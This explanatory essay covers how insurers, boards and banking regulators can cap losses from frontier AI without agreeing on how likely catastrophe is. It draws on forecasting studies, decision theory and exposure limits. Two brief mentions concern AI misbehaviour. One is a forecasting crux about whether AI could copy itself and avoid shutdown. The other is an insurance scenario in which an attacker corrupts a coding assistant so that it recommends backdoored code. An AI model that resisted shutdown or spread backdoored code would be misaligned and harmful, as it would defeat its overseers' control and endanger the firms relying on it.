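# Managing frontier AI exposure without first agreeing on probabilities of catastrophe

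## What does it mean to manage exposure to AI without agreeing how likely disaster is?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the systems that companies build on them. Exposure, a term from finance and insurance, is the most that a person, firm or state stands to lose if some event happens, regardless of how likely the event is. Managing exposure to frontier AI means deciding in advance how large a loss to allow and who must have the money to cover it. Banks and insurers have long done this for defaults, hurricanes and market crashes, and some of their methods need less agreement about probabilities than one might expect. This matters for AI because informed people disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

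Insurers, company boards and governments have to make decisions about AI without waiting for agreement on how likely disaster is. An insurer renewing its business policies for 2027 must decide whether they cover harm done by a customer's AI agents, programs that plan and take actions with little human oversight. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that most of the insurance industry's exposure to such agents comes from silent cover, which insurers provide without having intended or priced it because their cyber and liability policies do not mention AI. Some insurers have started to add exclusions, which remove a kind of loss from cover and leave the customer to bear it. Company boards must still decide how much work to give agents. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption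 for fear of errors, and only one firm in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. In June 2026 the United States government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains frontier AI models).

### How far apart the estimates are

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects the guesses of several well-known people. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said 10% to 20% and told CNN that anybody who gives such a number is making a wild guess. They may be guessing about different events, since some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use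 it to mean humans losing control of society.

More careful attempts to estimate the risk have not produced agreement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the chance of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and explaining their reasons in writing. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say and gave prizes for good written arguments. The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters,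 according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

Individual estimates varied far more than those medians suggest. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, an online forum post, calculated from the tournament's data that the 5th-percentile estimate of extinction from AI was about one in a million and the 95th-percentile estimate was 37%, excluding seven participants. Debate barely narrowed the gap. The institute reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds, even though they were offered money for persuading others. The wording of the question may also affect the answers. According to a reader's comment under that announcement, members of the public gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An institute employee replied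 that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this effect, though nobody had tested it.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "concerned" participants, all domain experts, and 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would shift their beliefs the most, most of them due to be settled by 2030. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI.

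Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with both medians close to 90%. The sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. One of the best shared cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Evidence from the next few years will therefore probably not settle the matter for insurers or regulators.

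Past accuracy does not clearly show whom to believe either. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found the experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the experts had given the result that language models achieved a 25% chance, and the superforecasters had given it 7.2%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This favours the experts on the pace of AI, but it is little evidence that their forecasts of extinction are more accurate.

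*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the institute's survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey defined catastrophe much as the tournament had, as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, but asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

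| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (Hadshar) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 (Hadshar) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

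The 2026 experts' estimates of catastrophe risk for 2100 are close to those of the 2022 superforecasters if they assume slow AI progress, and close to those of the 2022 experts if they assume rapid progress. Disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be partly disagreement about how fast AI will progress. However, the panels had different members, so the match could be a coincidence.

Experts and superforecasters nearly agree about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the chance that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%, while the public said 35%.

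Language models' estimates of existential risk from AI vary much less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 models from 33 developers, with a median of 10.0% and the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Because these models were trained on overlapping human writing, their agreement is weak evidence about the actual risk.

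People who disagree about how likely disaster is can still agree on what to do. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Decision theorists also have rules for choosing without probabilities. But an insurer setting a price cannot treat 1% and 25% alike, because a 25% chance of the same loss calls for a premium 25 times as large.

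### Risk, uncertainty and events that nobody has listed

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible events and can put probabilities on them, as with dice or, roughly, house fires. Under uncertainty, they can list the events but have no sound basis for the probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that frontier AI is a harder case because nobody can list all the possible events. They call this "radical uncertainty", a term they take from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King.

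They compare AI with medicine. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will injure the liver, but they know what liver injury is, which tests reveal it and what it costs to treat. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Nobody can describe in comparable detail what a biological weapon designed with the help of AI would look like, how an attacker would use it, or how the losses would spread. The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot foresee every harm before release, because users keep finding new applications and new ways to prompt it.

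A standard formula from insurance makes the difficulty more exact. The total loss X over a period t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of harmful events in the period and each Z is the size of one loss. Knight's uncertainty strikes at N: people can describe the event but not how often it will come. An event that nobody has thought of strikes at Z as well, because nobody can estimate its cost.

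Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. An analyst who works only from past losses sees only the last group. Writing detailed scenarios moves events from the first group into the second, where analysts can at least estimate their cost. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from terrorism scenarios. For 2024, it described a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, in a light wind from the south-west, and asked each insurer to estimate its losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers. An insurer can do that from its list of policies without any view on how likely the bomb is.

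### Probability, severity and exposure

Suppose an insurer sells each of 200 firms a policy that pays up to $5 million a year for harm done by the firm's AI agents. The insurer's exposure is 200 times $5 million, or $1 billion. Then suppose a faulty update to one AI model causes 60 of the firms to lose $2 million each. The severity of that event for the insurer is $120 million. Neither figure depends on the event's probability, which two of the insurer's analysts might put at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 a year.

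To cover this one event, the first analyst would charge each firm $600 a year and the second $60,000, before costs and profit. They can still agree on the insurer's exposure, because it follows from the contracts. If the insurer cuts the limit on each policy to $1 million, its exposure falls to $200 million, whichever analyst is right. If the policies apply that limit to every cause, it holds even for accidents neither analyst has imagined.

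A policy limit caps only the insurer's loss. A firm that loses $8 million under a $5 million policy bears $3 million itself, and an injured third party may recover nothing if the firm then fails. The insurer also cannot add up its exposure unless it knows which of its policies cover AI, which is partly why silent cover is dangerous.

### How insurance and capital work

An insurer collects a premium, the price of cover, from many customers and pays the claims of the few who suffer a loss. Each policy has a limit, the most it will pay. The arrangement works best when claims are independent. Suppose each of the same 200 firms has an independent 1% chance per year of a full $5 million claim. On average, two firms claim each year, for a total of $10 million. Some years are worse, but more than six claims, or $30 million, would occur less than once in 200 years on average.

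That $30 million is the insurer's value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed only with a stated probability over a stated period. Here the probability is 1 in 200 over a year. Premiums should cover the average loss of $10 million. The insurer would need about $20 million more in capital, which is money held beyond its expected obligations to absorb unexpected losses.

If all 200 firms run their agents on the same model, one defect could trigger every claim together. With the chance of that defect again at 1% per year, the average loss is still $10 million, but the 1-in-200 loss is now the full $1 billion. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for claims that one event could trigger together. If the chance of the defect is 0.4% instead of 1%, value at risk drops to zero, because the disaster is now expected less than once in 200 years. Of two analysts whose estimates differ by 0.6 percentage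 points, one would therefore tell the insurer to hold about $1 billion and the other would tell it to hold nothing, and the forecasters in the institute's studies differed by far more than that.

Insurers buy insurance of their own, called reinsurance. A reinsurer might agree to pay the part of an insurer's losses between $100 million and $400 million, leaving the insurer with the first $100 million and anything above $400 million. Reinsurers can make such promises because they spread them over many places and unrelated perils, such as hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan. A widely used AI model could cause claims in both places at the same time. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Past losses are also a less useful guide than usual because the length of task that agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly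 every four months, so last year's claims came from less capable agents.

### Three kinds of loss and three tools

How much financial protection can help depends on the kind of loss. The most familiar kind is many correlated commercial losses, where a shared model fails and thousands of firms lose data, business or money at once. Cash can compensate for nearly all of this harm if insurers hold enough to pay the claims when they arrive together.

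A single disaster with mass casualties may cause losses greater than private insurers can pay. Forecasters in the institute's 2026 survey most often expected major AI harms to come from errors introduced into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Money can support survivors and rebuild a power grid, but insurers' reaction to the disaster may add to the losses. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the market for terrorism insurance collapsed, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. For losses on this scale, Trout and colleagues propose special institutions, including a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers and a government backstop, which is a promise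 to pay losses above what private parties can bear.

Permanent or civilisation-wide loss includes human extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and a lasting loss of human control. It also includes the death of a tenth of the world's people, because no insurer or treasury could compensate for it. Compensation requires survivors to pay and receive it, and an economy in which money still buys things. People also disagree most about how likely these losses are, even though compensation can do least to repair them.

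Firms can manage exposure directly with three tools from financial risk management. An exposure limit caps in advance what a firm can lose to one counterparty, cause or event. The insurer in the example might cap its total coverage of customers that share a model at $200 million. A reverse stress test starts from a firm's failure, or a set loss of its capital, and works back to the events that would cause it. A scenario capital requirement makes a firm hold enough capital to survive specified scenarios, such as a defect in a shared model that reaches every customer in the same week.

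## What can be decided without a probability?

An exposure limit costs money, so someone has to decide whether it is worth having. Suppose a company runs much of its business on AI agents and would lose $5 billion if the model behind them failed badly. It could limit its exposure for $10 million a year by spreading the work over several models and giving some of it back to people. Assume for simplicity that this would prevent the whole loss. Three directors put the annual chance of such a failure at 0.01%, 0.5% and 10%. They agree about everything in this table, which leaves out probabilities.

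| Result for the year, in millions of dollars | No disaster | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Cap exposure | −10 | −10 |
| Do not cap | 0 | −5,000 |

Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for choosing from such a table. They usually measure outcomes in utility, a number for how much the person choosing values an outcome. Dollars can replace utility here if the company regards losing $5 billion as 500 times as bad as losing $10 million.

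### Rules that use no probabilities

The least controversial rule is dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case, so nobody has a reason to choose the dominated option. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, calls this the principle of admissibility. It would rule out a cap that cost $12 million and gave the same protection as the $10 million cap. But the $10 million cap is worse than no cap in a quiet year and better in a disaster, so dominance does not settle the directors' choice.

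Under maximin, people compare only the worst outcomes and take the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst result is a $10 million loss with the cap and a $5 billion loss without it, so the directors buy the cap. They would still buy it if it cost $4.9 billion a year. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed this rule, but Savage considered it "utterly untenable" for statistics and gave the example of a ladder that might be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit of utility, falling from it loses 10, and using it safely gains 1. Someone who follows maximin throws the ladder away no matter how many tests suggest it is sound, because the worst outcome of climbing it is still a fall. A company that followed maximin would ignore safety tests of its AI models unless they ruled out disaster completely.

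Savage's alternative was to compare regrets. The regret of an option is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. In a quiet year, the regret of buying the cap is the $10 million spent on it. In a disaster, the regret of having no cap is $4.99 billion. Under minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again the cap. However, the directors would stop buying it if its price rose above $2.5 billion, because the regret of buying it in a quiet year would then be larger than the regret of not having it in a disaster.

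Savage also allowed people to choose by lottery. If the directors buy the cap with probability q, their expected regret is 10q million dollars in a quiet year and 4,990(1 − q) million in a disaster. Both equal $9.98 million when q is 0.998, slightly less than the $10 million regret of buying the cap for certain. Strictly, then, the directors should draw lots with a 99.8% chance of buying it. Few boards would do that, but if costs and protection scale together, the directors could get the same result by capping 99.8% of the exposure.

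The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out a stranger defect in minimax regret. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Savage compared this to telling a butcher, "Seeing that you have geese, I'll take a duck instead of a chicken". Suppose the cap costs $3 billion, so the directors go without it. A bank then offers a contract that would cost them $6 billion in a quiet year and leave them $2 billion ahead in a disaster. The largest regrets are now $5 billion for the cap, $6 billion for the contract and $7 billion for doing nothing, so the directors turn the contract down and buy the cap.

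Savage accepted the objection but thought the rule could still be a useful rule of thumb when the largest regret is small compared with what the alternatives put at risk. The $10 million cap fits that description well, but the $3 billion cap does not.

### Why people avoid unknown odds

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked whether people always act as if they had assigned probabilities to events. He described two urns, one containing 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix and the other containing exactly 50 of each. A player bets on a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour. Most people Ellsberg asked had no preference between the colours, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix whichever colour they bet on.

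No probability can explain both preferences. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn when betting on black, they seem to think the same about black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

Another version uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". This violates the sure-thing principle, a central axiom of Savage's theory, which implies that adding yellow to both bets should not reverse the preference. Ellsberg relied on informal questioning, but cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that gave similar results. Many people, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested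 him, kept to their choices even after thinking about the conflict with the principle.

Ellsberg concluded that people respond not only to payoffs and probabilities but also to how far they trust the information behind their estimates, a factor he called ambiguity. This provided a behavioural test of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Ellsberg expected ambiguity to be high where information is scarce, unreliable or conflicting, or where people's expectations differ widely. Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet all of these conditions.

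### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, developed a formal theory of this behaviour. A person who knows too little to settle on one probability keeps a set of them, C. They work out the expected utility of each option under every probability in the set and judge the option by the lowest figure:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], taken over all P in C

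Here f is an option, u(f) is the utility of its outcome, and E_P is the average outcome if the probability is P. Suppose someone thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%. The lowest expected value of a $100 bet on either colour is then $40, compared with $50 for the known urn, so they prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if they were using this formula with some set of probabilities. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking options consistently, but two are less familiar. The first is that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it after mixing both with the same sure outcome. The second is that someone who likes two options equally should like a coin toss between them at least as much. For example, a coin toss between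 betting on red and betting on black in the unknown urn gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix of balls, so it removes the ambiguity.

The board has to choose which probabilities to include, because the theorem does not specify them, and the decision depends entirely on the highest one. If the directors use everything from 0.01% to 10%, their highest expected loss without the cap is $500 million, so they would pay up to that amount for it. If they included nothing above 0.1%, the highest expected loss would be $5 million, and they would not buy the cap for $10 million. If they included the estimate of someone who considered the disaster 99.99% likely, they would pay almost $5 billion.

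Ellsberg's own rule is less extreme. It takes a weighted average of the expected result under a person's best estimate and the worst result they consider reasonable, with more weight on the best estimate the more they trust it. Suppose a director's best estimate is 0.1% but they cannot exclude 10%. They would buy the cap unless they put about 99% of the weight on their best estimate. Ellsberg noted that the rule tends to favour familiar activities over new ones, "even perhaps at high risk", because people think they know the odds of what they already do. A company could therefore wrongly treat agents it has used for a year as a known risk.

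Savage proposed another rule, for groups that share the same goals but disagree about probabilities, as a jury may. Each member works out the expected loss from each decision compared with the option they think best, and the group chooses the decision with the smallest maximum loss to any member. With the $10 million cap, the director at 0.01% thinks the company is wasting $9.5 million, and the others expect no loss. Without the cap, the director at 10% thinks it is giving up $490 million. The group therefore buys the cap.

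Savage called this rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do. Members could also misstate their probabilities to get their way. Savage expected whoever applied the rule to exclude opinions that almost all informed people would consider absurd, but people disagree about which opinions on AI are absurd.

The rules agree about the $10 million cap and come apart as its price rises.

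| Rule (options chosen without lotteries) | $10 million | $300 million | $600 million | $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Maximin | Cap | Cap | Cap | Cap |
| Minimax regret | Cap | Cap | Cap | No cap |
| Maxmin expected utility, 0.01% to 10% | Cap | Cap | No cap | No cap |
| Savage's group rule, same three directors | Cap | No cap | No cap | No cap |

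### The break-even credence

A simpler approach is to ask how likely the disaster would have to be for the cap to be worth its price. If the cap costs c a year and removes a loss of L, it pays for itself on average when the yearly probability p satisfies

p × L > c, or p > c/L

Here c/L is $10 million divided by $5 billion, or 0.2%. Each director only needs to compare this figure with their own estimate of the disaster's annual probability. At 0.5% the expected loss is $25 million and at 10% it is $500 million, so those two directors agree on the cap although their estimates differ by a factor of 20. At 0.01% the expected loss is $500,000, so the third director will reasonably refuse.

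The break-even credence depends on the other figures. It would rise to 0.4% if the cap prevented only half the loss, and to 0.8% if the cap prevented a quarter. At 0.8%, the director whose credence is 0.5% would no longer support the cap. If a $5 billion loss would bankrupt the company, the directors might consider it three times as bad as its dollar value suggests, which would lower the break-even credence to about 0.07%.

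Comparing forecasts for events by a given date with this threshold requires converting them into yearly rates. For example, in 2026 experts and superforecasters gave 62% and 70% chances of one of the smaller AI disasters by the end of 2050. Spread evenly, those chances come to about 4% and 5% a year. Most such events would not cost a given company $5 billion. But if about one in 20 did, the cap would pay for itself on either forecast, and the much wider disagreement about extinction would not affect the decision.

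### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

Real decisions involve other uncertain quantities besides a single probability. In the early 2000s Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for such cases. They look for policies that do tolerably well across many models of the future, rather than the best policy for one forecast.

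Analysts first agree with the decision makers on the possible policies, the uncertain factors and what would count as failure. They then run each policy through computer models hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and search the results for the combinations of conditions that make a policy fail. The decision makers revise the policy to deal with those conditions and repeat the exercise. They wait until near the end to ask how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be to change their choice, which is again a break-even question.

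For the company, analysts might vary the price of the cap, the size of the loss and the share of the loss that the cap prevents. They would find that the cap can cost more than the expected loss it prevents, even at a yearly probability of 0.5%. If the loss were only $1 billion and the cap prevented half of it, the company would pay $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million. The directors might then choose a cheaper cap that tightens automatically as the company gives more work to agents.

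Robust decision making still requires judgement about probability. Somebody has to decide how far each assumption can vary, and leaving a possibility out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Counting the simulated futures in which a policy succeeds also treats every simulated future as equally likely. But people can often agree on a wide range of assumptions to test when they cannot agree on a single forecast.

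In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people accept the same decision for different reasons. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species, some because they value nature for itself and others because the species might yield a medicine. Sunstein argued that courts and societies depend on such agreements, since they could not function if they had to settle every question of principle first. The directors whose estimates are 0.5% and 10% could agree on the cap in the same way.

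Such an agreement may not last if circumstances change. If the price of the cap rose to $30 million, the director who estimates 0.5% would stop supporting it, and the director who estimates 10% might be surprised if the two had never discussed their reasons. If they wrote down the break-even figure when they agreed, they would know when to reopen the question.

### Do these rules only hide a probability?

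The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who claim to decide without probabilities are deceiving themselves. His *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) criticised the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to work out what a just society would look like. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that required a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the New Yorker must refuse it, however safe flying is. Anyone who consistently followed maximin would also be unable to cross a street or drive over a bridge.

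Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible results, but only where maximising expected utility would do as well or nearly as well. The $10 million cap is such a case for anyone whose credence is above 0.2%. Rawls defended maximin only when people have little basis for probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and face alternatives that could end in something intolerable. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two disagreed about moral ideals and that neither had simply made a mistake in decision theory. Even if that excuses Rawls, it does not justify a company's use of maximin to decide what to spend.

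Harsanyi's more damaging objection was that following maximin implicitly gives the worst outcome a probability of one, or nearly one. He illustrated this with a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever bet people take, they act as if they had judged the candidate's chance of winning to be above or below 50%.

The company's decision supports Harsanyi's argument. Under maximin, the directors would pay up to $5 billion for the cap, as they would if disaster were certain. Minimax regret gives the same decision as assuming a 50% chance of disaster, maxmin expected utility the same as assuming 10%, and Savage's group rule the same as assuming about 5%. A director who thought 50% was absurdly high could reasonably ask why the board should act on it.

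Ellsberg's urns provide a reply, because no single probability can reproduce all the choices a person makes between them. The same is true of the directors if they use maxmin expected utility. To sell someone else cover against the $5 billion loss, they would want at least $500 million, the expected cost at 10%. To buy such cover with no exposure of their own, they would pay at most $500,000, the expected payout at 0.01%. Harsanyi would consider this irrational, while Ellsberg thought it reasonable for people who distrust their own estimates. Either way, a board that uses such a rule must still judge which probabilities to take seriously, and it should state that judgement openly.

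### Losses with no upper limit

The break-even calculation needs a figure for the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how expected-value reasoning can break down without one. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much a society should give up today to have one extra, certain unit of consumption in the future. In a standard model the answer is proportional to

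E[C^(−η)]

where C is future consumption relative to today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when consumption has fallen to 1% of today's level.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that this expected value can be infinite. It assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, that nothing stops consumption from getting that low, and that people must use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Allowing for errors in that estimate gives the distribution a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. The harm then grows faster than its probability shrinks, which makes the expected value infinite. Adding a floor to consumption makes it finite, but it can still grow without limit as the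 floor approaches zero. Weitzman attributed the problem to the inability of prior knowledge to put narrow enough bounds on total damage.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the climate economist William Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that the theorem's conditions do not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. If the tail is thin, consumption has a firm floor, or the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some point, the expected value is finite and ordinary analysis works. Weitzman (2011) answered critics by stressing the simple ideas behind the theorem over its technical details. Even when the expected value is finite, it may depend mostly on a floor or a tail that nobody can measure.

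The theorem does not affect the company's decision, because the company cannot lose more than $5 billion. But the more someone values avoiding extinction, the further the break-even credence for any measure that would prevent it falls towards zero. Almost any credence then justifies almost any such measure, so the calculation no longer helps anyone choose between them. It also does not support financial caps, since capping a company's losses does not prevent extinction.

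### When the disagreement does not matter

People don't need to resolve a disagreement about probability if all their estimates are on the same side of the break-even figure. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, which builds on Gilboa and Schmeidler's work, calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set. It calls a choice subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. For the directors at 0.5% and 10%, buying the cap is objectively rational. If the group includes the director at 0.01%, buying it is only subjectively rational, and that director can fairly object.

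They must also agree well enough about the cost of the cap, the size of the loss and how much of it the cap would prevent. Agreement is easiest when contracts fix the amounts, as with an insurance limit, and hardest for harms that nobody has yet imagined.

The choice should also be only between having the full cap and having none. Suppose $4 million a year would reduce the possible loss from $5 billion to $1 billion, and another $6 million would remove the rest. The break-even credence is 0.1% for the $4 million and 0.6% for the $6 million. The director at 0.5% prefers the full cap to none but would rather spend only the $4 million, while the director at 10% wants the full cap. The more finely a board can adjust a limit, the more the directors' probabilities matter.

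Disagreement can make a deal easier. A sceptic who puts the annual chance of disaster at 0.01% would expect to pay out $500,000 a year for covering the $5 billion loss, and would sell that cover for $10 million. A buyer who puts the chance at 10% would think it worth $500 million. But the cover is worthless unless the seller can pay $5 billion after a disaster, and a seller who considers the disaster almost impossible has little reason to keep that much money ready.

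## How do exposure limits cap a loss that nobody can price?

Banking regulators use exposure limits to stop one borrower's failure from bringing down a bank. Insurers can similarly limit their combined exposure to customers that use the same AI model.

### The large-exposures rule in banking

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets minimum standards for international banks. Its *Large exposures* standard limits a bank's exposure to any one counterparty, such as a borrower or trading partner, to 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital. Tier 1 is a bank's core capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, which absorbs losses while the bank stays in business. The limit falls to 15% when both parties are global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the whole financial system. A bank with $40 billion of Tier 1 capital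 can therefore have up to $10 billion of exposure to a single manufacturer.

Banks must report every exposure of 10% or more to their supervisor. A bank that exceeds the limit must tell the supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly. The committee issued the rule in 2014 and it took effect in January 2019, according to the Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Large exposures standard* (2022).

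The rule uses no default probability because it is a backstop for rules that depend on estimates of risk. Under the main capital rules, banks hold more capital against riskier loans. That calculation assumes a bank has spread its money over infinitely many tiny loans, so that no single default matters. Real banks make some very large loans, and a borrower that looks safe may still fail. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wanted banks to survive the sudden collapse of a large counterparty.

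Open Risk Manual's *Large Exposures Framework* criticises the limit as "rather arbitrary", partly because it is the same for safe and risky counterparties. But if banks could lend more to borrowers they considered safe, the limit would protect them least when they had misjudged a borrower. More seriously, the rule covers only one failure at a time. If four unrelated counterparties at the 25% limit failed together and repaid nothing, the bank would lose all its Tier 1 capital. The rule also exempts exposures to governments.

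Defining a counterparty still requires some judgement about probability. A bank must treat several firms as one if the failure of any of them would very likely bring down the others. For example, the firms may have the same owner, one may earn at least half its revenue from another, or they may depend on the same lender for most of their funding, with no replacement available. A bank doesn't have to combine firms if it can show they would find another supplier or lender in time. Supervisors therefore need to judge whether one failure would lead to another, but not how likely the first failure is.

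### A cap calculated from an insurer's contracts

In August 2026 the reinsurer Gen Re published an example that applies similar reasoning to AI. An insurer has sold 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $2 million limit, to medium-sized firms. The average premium is $15,000 a year, so the insurer collects $150 million annually. In an ordinary year about 200 firms claim an average of $250,000 each, or $50 million in total. The insurer knows these figures from its own records and can use them to set a price.

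Software developers at 4,000 of the firms use the same AI coding assistant. Suppose an attacker corrupts the model behind it so that it recommends code containing a hidden backdoor. No insurer can estimate the probability of such an event from past records, because there are none. But the insurer can multiply 4,000 policies by the $2 million limit on each to find that it would lose at most $8 billion.

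The insurer could then add a sub-limit, a lower ceiling inside each policy for one kind of loss. With a sub-limit of $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, the same event would cost at most $400 million. Gen Re's general calculation is

largest addition to the loss ratio = (n × s) / P

where n is the largest number of policyholders that depend on one supplier, s is the sub-limit and P is the total premium. The loss ratio is claims as a share of premium. Here the event would add about 267%, and ordinary claims would bring the year's total to 300%.

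| Terms of cover | Policies affected | Most that one event can cost | Multiple of yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million limit | 4,000 | $8 billion | 53 |
| $100,000 sub-limit | 4,000 | $400 million | 2.7 |
| $2 million limit | 10,000 | $20 billion | 133 |
| $100,000 sub-limit | 10,000 | $1 billion | 6.7 |

The $400 million figure depends on a map of which customers rely on which suppliers. An event that spread through a supplier missing from the map could affect more than 4,000 customers. The $1 billion figure does not require a map, because no more than 10,000 policies can be affected. This bound is much weaker, but the insurer can calculate it from the number of policies and their wording.

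For this to work, the sub-limit must apply to any widespread event, whatever its source. Model wording for cyber policies defines such an event by the number of computer systems it affects outside the policyholder's own. The default is five, but insurers can change it. The number needs to be low because if an insurer set it at 1,000 and each customer had one system, an event affecting nearly 1,000 customers would not count as widespread. The insurer could then owe close to $2 billion if every claim reached its policy limit, five times the cap for the coding assistant.

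Reinsurers protect themselves in a similar way. Most cyber reinsurance is quota share, in which the reinsurer receives a fixed share of the premiums and pays the same share of the claims. Many contracts also have a loss-ratio cap, which limits the reinsurer's total payments, typically to about 300% of the premium it receives and rarely to more than 400%.

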